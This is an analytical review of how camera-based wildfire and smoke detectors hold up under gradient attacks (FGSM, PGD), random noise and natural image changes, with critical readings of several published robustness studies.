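# Adversarial robustness of camera-based fire and smoke detectors

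## How cameras detect fire, and what robustness means

Camera-based fire detectors are neural networks that search images for flame or smoke, so that a fire service can respond while a fire is still small. The cameras are mounted on peaks, towers, buildings or aircraft. A detector is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when the image changes a little, and adversarially robust if it does so even when someone chose the change to cause an error. An error can be a missed detection, where the model fails to detect fire or smoke, or a false alarm, where it detects fire or smoke that isn't there.

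### From the mountaintop to the dispatcher

ALERTCalifornia is one example of a camera network used to detect wildfires. The University of California San Diego runs it with the state fire agency, CAL FIRE, and other partners. Each camera turns through a full circle about every two minutes and takes 12 high-definition frames per turn (Burke, 2026, *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*). At that rate, one camera takes about 8,640 frames a day.

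The frames travel over a network link to a neural network, which outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, often one for each suspicious region. Software discards anything that scores below a threshold, and many systems add further filters. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a cascade with a threshold of 0.40 for fire and 0.55 for smoke. A detection must also cover between 0.3% and 85% of the frame, have a plausible colour and persist over several consecutive frames. A cooldown then prevents repeat alerts about the same source.

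In California, the system compares camera angles to verify the location before it sends an alert. The alert includes a percentage of certainty and an estimated position, as ALERTCalifornia explained in 2023, and trained watchstanders vet it. The cameras do not dispatch engines or aircraft on their own, as GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* reported in 2025. Watchstanders can reject a false alarm, but they have no alert to review when the system misses a fire. The fire service then depends on a 911 call or on someone who happens to be watching the feed.

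How often a detector misses fires depends heavily on its confidence threshold. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two publicly available detectors on the 4,306 test images of D-Fire, a public collection of fire and smoke pictures. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. At 0.25, the miss rates fell to 4.3% and 2.3%, with false alarms on 2.4% and 2.9% of the fire-free images. Confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, so scores from different models are not directly comparable. The median threshold needed to hold misses to 5% was 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other.

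At a false alarm rate of 2.4%, a single camera analyzing 8,640 frames a day would produce about 207 false alarms. The real figure should be lower, because D-Fire's fire-free images often show scenes that resemble fire or smoke, and because successive frames repeat the same cloud. Even so, the estimate explains why operators use filters and people to check detections that pass the threshold. The threshold also matters for robustness. A perturbation, meaning any change to the input image, can hide a plume from the detector without erasing it, because it only has to push the score below the threshold.

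### Classifiers, object detectors and their designs

A classifier gives a whole image one label, such as fire, smoke or neither. A single label is coarse for a wide mountain view, so Hamdan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection*, cut each frame into overlapping squares of 224 × 224 pixels and computed a fire probability for each. An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a confidence score. To decide whether to raise an alarm, a system usually compares the highest score in the image with the threshold.

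Both kinds of model come in two main designs. A convolutional network applies small filters across the image in successive layers, combining simple local patterns such as edges into textures and shapes. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors, widely used in fire research, are mostly convolutional. A transformer divides the image, or features computed from it, into pieces and calculates how strongly each piece should influence every other. This lets distant parts of the image affect each other directly, but transformers usually need more training data to do well.

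### Why early smoke is hard

Cameras catch fires early by detecting smoke rather than flames, according to IEEE Climate Magazine's *Panoramic AI Cameras Spot Wildfires in Remote Areas* (2026), but a young plume is hard to detect, partly because it is tiny. *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection* (Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues, 2024) compared the public datasets and found that the average smoke box covers 0.175% of the picture in one set of 1,661 images from fixed Californian cameras. Many detectors shrink their input to 640 × 640 pixels, which leaves the average box with the area of a square about 27 pixels on a side. The surveillance cascade with its 0.3% minimum size would discard the average plume in that dataset. Sandireddy tried a milder filter that ignored boxes below 0.1% of the image. At the strictest target, a 1% miss rate, the filter raised the two detectors' false alarm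 rates on fire-free images from 9.2% and 6.9% to 19.1% and 21.9%.

Smoke is also semi-transparent and has no fixed shape, but a plume's size seems to affect detection more than its faintness does. In *SmokeBench*, Qi, Li and Barnes (2025) sorted smoke images by the area of the plume and asked general-purpose AI models whether they contained smoke. GPT-4o, the best of those tested, found smoke in 52.9% of the images in the smallest fifth and 93.1% in the largest. When they sorted the images by contrast instead, it found smoke in 73.9% of the lowest-contrast fifth and 78.1% of the highest.

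Newer models still have this difficulty. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on single frames from fixed cameras, and the models found smoke in 51% to 64% of the frames that contained it. Adding an earlier smoke-free frame from the same camera raised the range to 55–74%, but four of the six models also gave more false alarms. Timing clues in the images may explain part of that gain, though in a rerun without them the extra frame still increased the share of smoke found by 6.3 percentage points. Specialised systems also use earlier images for comparison. In the airborne detector that *veriFIRE* (2026) describes, one network selects suspicious crops from an infrared stream and a second compares each crop with an earlier, fire-free view of the same spot.

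Smoke detectors also have few examples to learn from, since smoke is absent from most pixels of most frames and fires are rare, as Ide and Yang (2025) point out in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models*. They add that networks trained on little data are known to fail after slight changes to the input, which is a reason to expect smoke detectors to be fragile even when no one is attacking them.

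Many things look like fire or smoke to a detector. Hamdan and colleagues put fog and "waterdogs", natural formations shaped like smoke, in a separate class in their dataset. GovTech reported that the Californian software cannot always distinguish smoke from dust storms or clouds, and that its developers had to train it to ignore steam from a geothermal field. The images that caused Sandireddy's worst false alarms included a foggy forest, a cloudy mountain range and a bedroom with a lamp glowing on the wall. When Sandireddy set the threshold to miss 5% of all fire and smoke images, the detectors missed more than 8% of those that showed smoke alone. No threshold can recover some of the missed images, because the model drew no box on them even at a confidence of 0.001.

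Baydemir (2026) concluded in *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures …*, a review of detection systems, that thermal infrared generally penetrates smoke better than visible light does, but infrared cameras can confuse other hot surfaces with fire.

### How researchers keep score

Two ratios describe a detector's errors. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, and recall is the share of real fires or plumes that it reports:

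Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

The standard measure of how well an object detector's predicted box matches the true box is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around a smoke plume is 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The predicted box counts as correct if the required IoU is 0.50, but at 0.75 it counts as two errors, a false positive and a missed plume.

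This affects small plumes most. On a box 27 pixels wide, a four-pixel sideways error lowers the IoU to 0.74. Smoke has no firm edge, so two careful people could easily disagree by that much about where the box belongs.

Mean average precision (mAP) combines these measures into one number. For each class, evaluators lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. The mAP is the mean of these areas over the classes and, in the version most relevant here, over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

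A detector's mAP is an imperfect guide to whether it will raise an alarm. One of Sandireddy's detectors had an mAP of 0.746 at an IoU of 0.50 and only 0.424 averaged over stricter IoU thresholds. But when it was scored only on whether an image contained fire or smoke, a randomly chosen positive image scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one 99.3% of the time. A misplaced box lowers mAP but can still trigger an alarm, so a perturbation that halves a detector's mAP doesn't necessarily halve its alarms.

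### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Ide and Yang give the usual formal version. Let x be the original image, l the label the model gives it, and r the perturbation. The attacker looks for the r that solves

maximise Loss(x + r, l) subject to Distance(x, x + r) ≤ ε

The attacker increases the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, keeps the altered image close to the original. Without this limit, anyone could hide a fire by making the whole image black. The distance between the two images is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets the attacker make each pixel up to 8 steps brighter or darker, which most people would hardly notice.

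Papers on fire detection use "robustness" to mean resistance to three different things. The first is worst-case perturbations, which are exact or approximate solutions to the problem above. The second is random noise, which a random number generator produces without regard to the model. The third is natural change in the picture caused by weather or equipment, such as fog, blur, rain on the lens, or data lost on the link.

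Worst-case changes to an image can move a detector's score far more than random noise of the same size, as a toy model shows. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with every weight of the same size w. An attacker who can shift each value by ε shifts them all in the harmful direction and moves the score by n × w × ε. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by √n × w × ε. A 640 × 640 colour image holds 1,228,800 values, so the attacker's effect is about 1,100 times as large. Real networks are not simple sums and the ratio will differ, but the worst change within a given size limit is always at least as harmful as a random one within that limit. Failing a test with faint noise therefore reveals a real weakness, but a detector that passes may still be vulnerable to an attacker.

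Natural changes don't fit this scheme well. A bank of fog alters much of the picture by far more than any small budget allows, and nobody selected it to defeat the model. Natural changes can still make a model much less accurate. Hamdan and colleagues trained eight models on their own wildfire images and tested them on a different public collection. Even without an attacker, all eight lost accuracy, by between 1.6 and 12.7 percentage points.

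### Who attacks, where, and to what end

The standard reference for classifying attacks is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. According to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, the institute distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the system fully, from black-box attackers, who have limited access. In practice, a white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error, while a black-box attacker sees at most the outputs. Anyone can download the weights of the two detectors that Sandireddy tested, so an attacker can get white-box access to them without breaking in. An operator that keeps its model private is better protected, though an attacker may still try examples that worked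 on a similar public model.

Attacks also differ in where the attacker makes the change. A digital attack edits pixel values directly, which is how most laboratory tests work. A physical attack alters the scene or the lens, and the change must still work despite distance, changing light and camera movement. An intruder on the network link could also alter frames between the camera and the model. Laboratory results on digital attacks apply to a real camera network only if someone can reach the images at such a point.

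Finally, an attacker may want to hide a fire or cause a false alarm, and the rest of the pipeline affects how hard each is. If the alarm depends on the highest-scoring box, the attacker can cause a false alarm with one convincing box anywhere in the frame, but hiding a fire requires suppressing every box that would reveal it. Requiring detections in several consecutive frames makes false alarms harder to cause, but may make fires easier to hide because the attacker only has to interrupt the run. Comparing camera angles and human review also make false alarms harder to cause, but neither helps once the model has reported nothing.

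A search for "adversarial" and "fire detection" turns up many papers on generative adversarial networks and adversarial domain adaptation, which are different topics from adversarial robustness. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Hamdan and colleagues cite a 2019 example by Aslan and colleagues, who used such networks to detect wildfire smoke. Adversarial domain adaptation trains two networks against each other in a similar way, to help a model trained on one kind of image work on another. Neither method by itself measures what happens when somebody tampers with the input.

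Few studies measure the robustness of fire models. One from 2025 runs gradient attacks, including the one-step method FGSM, on fire and smoke classifiers. Ide and Yang tested smoke detectors by adding random noise and pasting in pictures of clouds. They chose this procedure because it needs no gradients, which let them compare convolutional networks with transformers. The *veriFIRE* project uses formal verification, a computer proof that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined set. Operators' records of real misses and false alarms are also evidence, but these errors almost never involve an attacker.

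## Gradient attacks on fire and smoke classifiers

Gradient attacks change a neural network's input image, using the same calculus that training uses to change its weights. Training software computes how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker who has the weights can do the same calculation for each pixel value, then adjust those values to increase the error.

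### A single step: FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) in 2014. If x is the original image and l its correct label, the perturbation r is, in the form that *Featurized Bidirectional GAN* (2018) gives,

r = ε × sign(∇ₓ Loss(x, l))

The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss by comparing the output with the correct label. Working backwards through the network gives the gradient, ∇ₓ Loss, which holds one number for each pixel value. If the number is positive, raising the pixel value would increase the loss, and if it is negative, lowering it would. FGSM uses only the sign of each number. It moves every pixel value, even those with little effect on their own, by the full budget ε in the direction that increases the loss, and clips any that leave the valid range.

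*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* demonstrates the method on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network designed for modest hardware. One step with ε = 0.10 changed the model's top label. That step is about 26 of the 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about 13 if they run from −1 to 1, as they often do for MobileNetV2. A paper therefore has to report both ε and the pixel scale for readers to judge how visible its attack was.

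### Aligned and random changes

Take the weighted-sum model described earlier and apply it to an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a common input size for classifiers. Such an image holds 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that each value may move by 2/255, or two brightness levels. An attacker who matches every change to the sign of its weight moves the score by

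150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

Random signs typically move it by only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03

The aligned change is 388 times as powerful, although both alter every value by the same amount and look equally faint.

Suppose the model converts its score s into a confidence with the common formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An image with a score of 5 then has a confidence of 99.3%. The aligned change lowers the score to −6.8 and the confidence to 0.1%, while a typical random change leaves the confidence at 99.3%. Testing more random patterns would hardly help, because a pattern that lowered the score to zero would lie about 164 standard deviations from the average. Stronger noise would hardly help either, because each random change would have to be about 776 brightness levels to match the attacker, and the scale spans only 255.

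In a linear model, the ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. It would be about 310 if the weights followed a bell curve, and about 123 if only a tenth of the inputs had any weight. Real networks are often close enough to linear to show the same effect when pixels change by only a few brightness levels, which limits what we can conclude from the noise tests in WARP, Ide and Yang's procedure.

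### Repeated steps: PGD

For a linear model FGSM is the best possible attack, since no other perturbation within the budget moves the score further. In a real network the gradient changes as the pixels move, and a sign that was right at the start of a step may be wrong by the end of it. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

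xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ Loss(xₜ, l)))

Here α is the step size and xₜ is the image after t steps. The projection, Proj, keeps each value within ε of its original. If the attacker starts at the original image and takes one step of size ε, PGD is the same as FGSM.

*Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* compares FGSM and PGD on a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, which had to tell AI-generated pictures from natural ones rather than detect fire. The network got 99.8% right before any attack. With a budget of 0.01, FGSM lowered its accuracy to 44.7% and PGD lowered it to 35.5%. With a budget of 0.05, accuracy was higher, at 50.9% under FGSM and 40.6% under PGD. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so both attacks must have missed changes at 0.05 that would have lowered accuracy further. Accuracy under any one attack shows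 only that the worst case is at least that bad.

### A fire and smoke classifier under FGSM

Ejaz, Hamza and Kim (2025), in *Channel Attention for Fire and Smoke Detection*, ran FGSM against their own classifier, which adds channel attention to MobileNetV2. A channel maps where one learned pattern, such as a colour or texture, occurs in the image. The attention module feeds each channel's average and maximum through a small network and multiplies the channel by the resulting weight, between 0 and 1. This should give more influence to channels that help separate fire from background.

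Ejaz and colleagues used a public collection of 3,000 images, with 1,000 each of fire, smoke and non-fire scenes. They trained on 2,400, used 300 to tune the model and kept 300 for testing, 100 from each class. The classifier was right on 95% of the unaltered test images, against 92% for MobileNetV2 without attention, a difference of nine images.

FGSM cut the accuracy from 95% to 41%, or from about 285 correct images to 123. The paper reports precision and recall for each class under attack. Because each class has exactly 100 test images, those figures also reveal how many images received each label:

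| Class | Precision | Recall | Images given this label | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.37 | 0.25 | 67 | 25 |
| Non-fire | 0.41 | 0.77 | 186 | 77 |
| Smoke | 0.45 | 0.21 | 47 | 21 |

A recall of 0.25 means the model recognised 25 of the 100 fires, so a precision of 0.37 means it applied the label "fire" 67 or 68 times. The same calculation gives 186 to 190 labels for non-fire and 47 for smoke. The three totals must add to 300, and only 67, 186 and 47 do.

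Ejaz and colleagues do not say how many fires the model mistook for non-fire scenes, the error that matters most to a fire service, but the counts give a range. Of the 186 images that the model labelled non-fire, 109 showed fire or smoke, so it missed 54.5% of the 200 images that should have raised an alarm. Between 49 and 72 of those misses were fires, and the rest were smoke. The model labelled the remaining misclassified fires "smoke", which would still have alerted someone. It also raised a false alarm on 23 of the 100 non-fire images.

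This form of FGSM pushes the model away from the correct label without steering it towards "non-fire" or any other label. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for one chosen label (Zarras et al., 2025, *Testing the limits*). An attacker who wanted to hide fires would choose "non-fire" and would probably hide more than 109 of the 200. However, the classifier reports only its highest-scoring label, and a camera system with a low alarm threshold might still have sent an alert for some of those images.

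### How much weight the 41% can bear

The sampling error on 300 images is about 6 percentage points either way, so the accuracy under this attack probably lies between 35% and 47%. The 54-point fall is far too large to be explained by the choice of test images. An attacker can push accuracy below the 33% expected from random guessing by steering the model towards wrong answers. PGD reduced the detector of AI-generated images to 35.5% on a two-class task, where guessing would score 50%. Ejaz and colleagues used only a one-step attack, and PGD with the same budget would probably have reduced the classifier's accuracy below the 41% they measured.

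More seriously, neither the text nor the results table gives a value for epsilon, the maximum change to each pixel. The paper describes the changes as subtle, but a reader cannot tell whether each pixel changed by two brightness levels or by 25. A 54-point drop would be alarming if the change were only two levels, but a change of 25 could add visible grain to the picture. Without epsilon, nobody can repeat the test exactly or compare its result fairly with another model's.

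The study also reports no test with random noise of the same size, so readers can't tell how much of the damage came from following the gradient. It doesn't report an attack on plain MobileNetV2 either. Channel attention raised accuracy on clean images, but its effect on how easily the model can be fooled is therefore unknown.

The paper gives the accuracy on clean images as 95% in some places and 97% in others, apparently because it describes two versions of the model. The 97% is for a version trained on 9,600 images, which Ejaz and colleagues produced by flipping, rotating and rescaling the original 2,400. One passage mixes up the two versions, quoting 97% in a comparison with other networks beside a table that gives 95%. The discussion also credits the extra images with a 7% gain in accuracy, which doesn't fit either figure. Ejaz and colleagues measure the attack's effect from 95%, so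 they probably attacked the version trained without the extra images. The difference matters little, because two percentage points on this test set is six images.

### What the LIME maps show

To see why the classifier failed, Ejaz and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a 2016 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. LIME estimates which parts of a picture a model's output depends on. It divides the picture into patches and makes many copies, hiding a different random set of patches in each. It then runs the model on all the copies and fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's score from which patches were visible. If the fire score drops whenever a certain patch is hidden, that patch gets a large weight, and the software highlights it.

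On unaltered colour images, the highlighted patches mostly covered the intense red and orange of the flames. After FGSM, they often lay on background objects or near the edges of the picture. The authors also drew maps for greyscale images and two other colour encodings and found similar disruption, though they considered the misclassifications most pronounced in ordinary red-green-blue images. They don't report accuracy under attack for each encoding, so the maps don't show that switching encodings would protect a detector.

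The shift from flame to background is consistent with the attack drawing the model away from the fire, but at least part of it may reflect a change in the label being explained. A LIME map explains one label at a time. If the clean image's map explains "fire" and the attacked image's map explains "non-fire", the second map would be expected to highlight background, because non-fire pictures contain trees and sky. The paper doesn't specify which label each map explains. It also shows only a few example images and doesn't measure how far the highlighted area moved, so the maps illustrate the failure but don't establish its cause.

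### A drone classifier under PGD

A search for other gradient or black-box tests from 2025 and 2026 on fire or smoke images found only one more. Kose and Zhou (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*, attacked a ResNet-50 that sorts aerial images into earthquake, fire, flood and normal scenes. They used 1,000 images per class, including 100 for testing. On the 400 unaltered test images, the model was 93.25% accurate. It recognised 98 of the 100 fires but also labelled 18 or 19 images from the other classes as fire.

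Kose and Zhou had full access to the model and, unlike Ejaz and colleagues, reported their settings. They tried PGD with three budgets, five step sizes and three numbers of steps, 45 combinations in all. Accuracy fell to between 21% and 31.25%, on a task where guessing would score 25%. A selection of the results shows how the settings mattered:

| Step size α | Steps | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
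|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 31.00% | 31.00% | 31.00% |
| 0.001 | 30 | 28.75% | 27.50% | 27.50% |
| 0.010 | 10 | 30.00% | 26.75% | 23.50% |
| 0.010 | 30 | 29.50% | 25.75% | 21.00% |
| 0.020 | 10 | 31.25% | 28.00% | 23.50% |
| 0.020 | 30 | 31.25% | 27.50% | 22.25% |

In the top row, ten steps of 0.001 can change a pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, which is less than even the smallest budget allows. The three budgets therefore give identical results, which suggests that the attack worked as described. A change of about 2.5 levels per pixel was enough to lower the model's accuracy by 62 points. Kose and Zhou found the perturbation nearly imperceptible even at the full 4/255.

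After that first sharp drop, stronger attack settings lowered accuracy surprisingly little. Undefended image classifiers commonly fall to almost zero accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255, yet this one never went below 25% at that budget. The attack may have been poorly tuned in places. At ε = 4/255 (about 0.016), for example, the step size of 0.020 exceeds the whole budget, so a single step can push a pixel value past the limit and the projection has to pull it back. These results, too, are better read as an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a determined attacker than as its worst case.

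The study doesn't break down its results under attack by class, so readers can't tell how many of the 100 fire images were classified as "normal", which would hide the fire, and how many as "flood" or "earthquake", which would still send someone to look. With 400 test images, each figure also has a sampling error of about 4 points, so most of the differences between neighbouring cells in the table mean little. Kose and Zhou then tested adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set.

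Kose and Zhou's model ended up with lower accuracy than Ejaz and colleagues' classifier, but this doesn't show that it is weaker, because the tests used different networks, numbers of classes and types of attack, and one of the attack budgets is unknown. In both tests, an attacker with full access removed more than half of the accuracy of a model that looked reliable on ordinary images.

### Untested: object detectors and black-box attacks

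Both studies attacked classifiers. The same search found no tests of gradient attacks on object detectors for fire or smoke, such as YOLO models. The classifier results don't directly apply to object detectors, because hiding a plume from a detector requires suppressing every box around it.

The search also found no black-box test on fire images, although outsiders are more likely to lack access to a model's weights. Zarras et al. describe several ways to attack without that access. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, computes the perturbation on the substitute and hopes that it also works on the real model. In a score-based attack, the attacker makes small changes to an image and estimates the gradient from how the model's confidence changes. If the model returns only its final label, the attacker can start from a heavily altered image that the model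 already misclassifies, then reduce the alteration for as long as the error persists.

Most of these methods need many outputs from the model, which a camera network that keeps its scores private wouldn't provide. A transfer attack needs none, and an attacker could train a substitute model on public collections of fire images. An operator with a private model would therefore most need to know how often a perturbation made for one fire model also fools another, but neither study measured this. Kose and Zhou list transfer and other black-box attacks as future work.

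Attackers can also target fire detectors without altering the images. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) deals with indoor cameras that train a shared model by sending in updates, without sharing their pictures. A compromised camera can take over the model by sending a corrupted update, after which the attacker does not need to alter each picture.

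## Image-wide noise tests on smoke detectors

Ide and Yang used random noise to test two object detectors for smoke, but no one appears to have run gradient attacks on such detectors. Their procedure, WARP (Wildfire Adversarial Robustness Procedure), has one test that spreads noise over the whole image and another that pastes in small pictures of clouds. They call the first a "global sanity check", a fair name, since it uses random noise rather than a worst-case attack.

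### The detectors and their training images

One of the detectors, YOLOv8n, is the smallest model in the eighth generation of YOLO, a convolutional network with 3.2 million parameters, or adjustable weights. The other, RT-DETR-l, is a transformer for real-time use, with 33 million parameters. Both started from weights learned on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Ide and Yang then trained them on 2,704 images from NEMO, a collection of wildfire smoke images, and used 337 more for validation. About 90% of the NEMO images contain smoke, and NEMO's creators cropped and enlarged the area around the plume.

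The test images were more realistic, consisting of 1,661 unedited frames from HPWREN, a Californian research network with mountaintop cameras. This seems to be the same set in which the average smoke box covers only 0.175% of the picture. Every test image contains smoke, so the results can't show how often either detector would raise an alarm over a view with no fire.

Without added noise, YOLOv8n had an mAP of 39.0 and RT-DETR-l had 32.2, on a scale of 0 to 100. When boxes needed an IoU of only 0.50 to count as correct, the scores were 72.0 and 69.7. The gap is narrower at this looser threshold, so part of the difference in mAP came from how closely the boxes fitted. YOLOv8n also flagged smoke in more images, drawing at least one box on 1,496 of the 1,661 (90%), compared with 1,102 (66%) for RT-DETR-l.

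Ide and Yang avoided gradients because they thought convolutional networks and transformers differ so much that each would need its own attack. The noise test uses only the image and the model's output, so it works on any detector, including a private one. But both models are open source, so gradients were available, and running PGD on both would have been a natural next step.

### What the noise does to an image

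WARP replaces each image x with

x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr

Here r holds one random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of the image's pixel values, σ, measures its overall contrast. The noise level a ranges from 0 to 1.

Take an image with a mean brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a σ of 0.2. At a = 0.21, the first term dims the image to 79% of its original brightness. The second adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.042, or about 11 of the 255 grey levels. If a faint plume was 0.05 brighter than the hillside behind it, the dimming shrinks that difference to about 0.04, slightly less than the noise in a single pixel. The same calculation for other noise levels gives:

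| Noise level a | Brightness kept | Noise, in grey levels | Smoke contrast, in grey levels | Contrast divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 5.1 | 11.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.21 | 79% | 10.7 | 10.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 15.3 | 8.9 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 20.4 | 7.7 | 0.38 |

Even at a = 0.21, the image still contains enough information to detect the plume, so a detector that misses it has failed to use that information. The noise differs from pixel to pixel, so it mostly cancels when a viewer or a network averages over an area. A plume 27 pixels on a side covers 729 pixels, and averaging over all of them reduces the noise from 0.042 to about 0.0016, while the smoke contrast is 25 times that. This fits Ide and Yang's observation that people could barely see the noise and mainly noticed that the image was darker.

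The noise is also mild compared with that in other robustness tests. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much a widely used set of image corruptions changes COCO pictures at each of five severity levels in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. Their figures imply a typical change of about 0.076 per pixel value for the mildest Gaussian noise and 0.29 for the strongest. In the example image, WARP's noise at a = 0.21 is little more than half as strong as the mildest Gaussian noise, and it reaches that level only near a = 0.40.

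These numbers depend on the image, because WARP scales the noise to σ. A hazy scene with a σ of 0.1 receives half as much noise as the example. Ide and Yang present this scaling as a way to fit the test to each image. But noise in a real camera depends mainly on the light and the electronics, so no value of *a* corresponds to a particular camera fault.

### How much accuracy the detectors lost

Ide and Yang raised a from 0 to 0.40 in steps of 0.001 and recorded the percentage of its original mAP that each model lost. Applying those percentages to the baselines gives the mAP that remained:

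| | YOLOv8n | RT-DETR-l |
|---|---|---|
| mAP without noise | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Loss at a = 0.21 | 50.8% | 86.5% |
| mAP remaining | 19.2 | 4.3 |
| Loss at a = 0.40 | 89.5% | 99.2% |
| mAP remaining | 4.1 | 0.2 |

The convolutional network, YOLOv8n, withstood more noise than RT-DETR-l, but neither model did well. At the highest noise level, YOLOv8n was about as inaccurate as RT-DETR-l was at roughly half that level.

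The preprint's abstract reports "more than 70% precision degradation" for the transformer compared with the convolutional network. This means that the transformer's loss at a = 0.21 was 70% larger than the convolutional network's (86.5% versus 50.8%), a difference of about 36 percentage points. "Precision" here means mAP, not the share of a detector's reports that are correct. The journal version's abstract drops the comparison and attributes "over 70%" degradation to transformers, which readers could take for the transformer's own loss. Ide and Yang chose a = 0.21 because the gap was widest there. At a = 0.40, the transformer's loss was only 11% larger, because both models had almost no mAP left.

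These losses don't directly measure missed fires, because mAP also falls when boxes are misplaced. For the noise tests, Ide and Yang report neither how many plumes each model missed altogether nor mAP at an IoU of 0.50, which would have shown how much of the loss came from badly placed boxes.

### Noise or dimming

As a rises, the formula adds more noise and also dims the image, which lowers its contrast, so the lost accuracy can't be attributed to either change alone. In the example image, dimming accounts for 88% of the total squared change in pixel values at every noise level, but that doesn't necessarily mean it did more harm to accuracy. Running the test once with only the dimming and once with only the noise would have separated the effects.

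Tests on infrared detectors show why this matters. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, applied 14 simulated corruptions, one at a time, to thermal images of people and road scenes. The table shows how a detector called Faster R-CNN performed after they trained all its layers on infrared images. Scores are average precision at an IoU of 0.50:

| Test images | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Reduced contrast |
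|---|---|---|---|
| People, from surveillance cameras (severity 5) | 93.7 | 67.5 | 0.0 |
| Road scenes, from a car (severity 2) | 77.6 | 28.1 | 75.5 |

Contrast loss severely degraded the first detector's performance but barely affected the second's, while noise did much more damage to the second. Differences in severity partly explain this. In the standard version of the contrast test, level 5 leaves 5% of the original contrast and level 2 leaves 30%. Medeiros and colleagues add that the road images were already of low quality, which made noise more harmful.

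WARP's dimming at a = 0.21 is much gentler than either contrast test, since it leaves 79% of the contrast. A detector of cars and people lost only two points at 30% contrast, and Qi and colleagues found that contrast made little difference to how often GPT-4o found smoke. These results suggest that noise harmed the smoke detectors more than dimming did, but this is only a reasonable guess, because smoke is fainter than a car in a thermal image and GPT-4o is not a trained smoke detector.

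The same infrared results suggest that smoke detectors may be unusually sensitive to noise. Under WARP's noise at a = 0.21, YOLOv8n kept 49% of its mAP and RT-DETR-l kept 13%, whereas the infrared person detector kept 72% of its average precision under noise about seven times as strong. The scores aren't directly comparable, because mAP also penalises loosely fitting boxes. A person in a thermal image also has a fairly sharp outline, which a smoke plume lacks.

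### Opposite errors

The two smoke detectors failed in different ways. Noise lowered YOLOv8n's confidence, in one example from 0.79 to 0.62, and the model tended to detect only clearly white smoke, which usually indicates a later stage of the fire. RT-DETR-l began to misclassify sky as smoke. On one noisy image without clouds, it drew a false box with a confidence of 0.59, while YOLOv8n drew none. In another example, both models misclassified clouds as smoke, with confidences of 0.37 and 0.41.

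Fire service staff who vet alerts would see RT-DETR-l's false alarms and know something was wrong, but they might not notice that YOLOv8n had raised no alert. At a threshold of 0.5, the box with a confidence of 0.59 would have triggered an alarm.

Lowering the confidence threshold would recover only some of the plumes YOLOv8n missed. mAP depends on how a model ranks its boxes, not on the confidence values, so a uniform drop in confidence would have left the model's mAP nearly unchanged. It fell by half, so the noise must also have made the model miss some plumes entirely, misplace its boxes or rank false boxes above true ones.

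The evidence for these patterns is thin. Ide and Yang give a general description and a few images they chose as representative, all at a = 0.21, but no count of false boxes for either model. A test with the same noise on a few thousand fire-free frames would show whether RT-DETR-l's false detections in the sky are common enough to matter.

### Whether the transformer design is at fault

In the journal version, Ide and Yang note that their result contradicts earlier studies, in which transformers resisted image-wide noise better than convolutional networks did. Those studies used larger datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST, each more than 20 times the size of WARP's training set. Ide and Yang suggest that their transformer had too little smoke data to learn from, and they expect transformers to overtake convolutional networks as training data become more varied.

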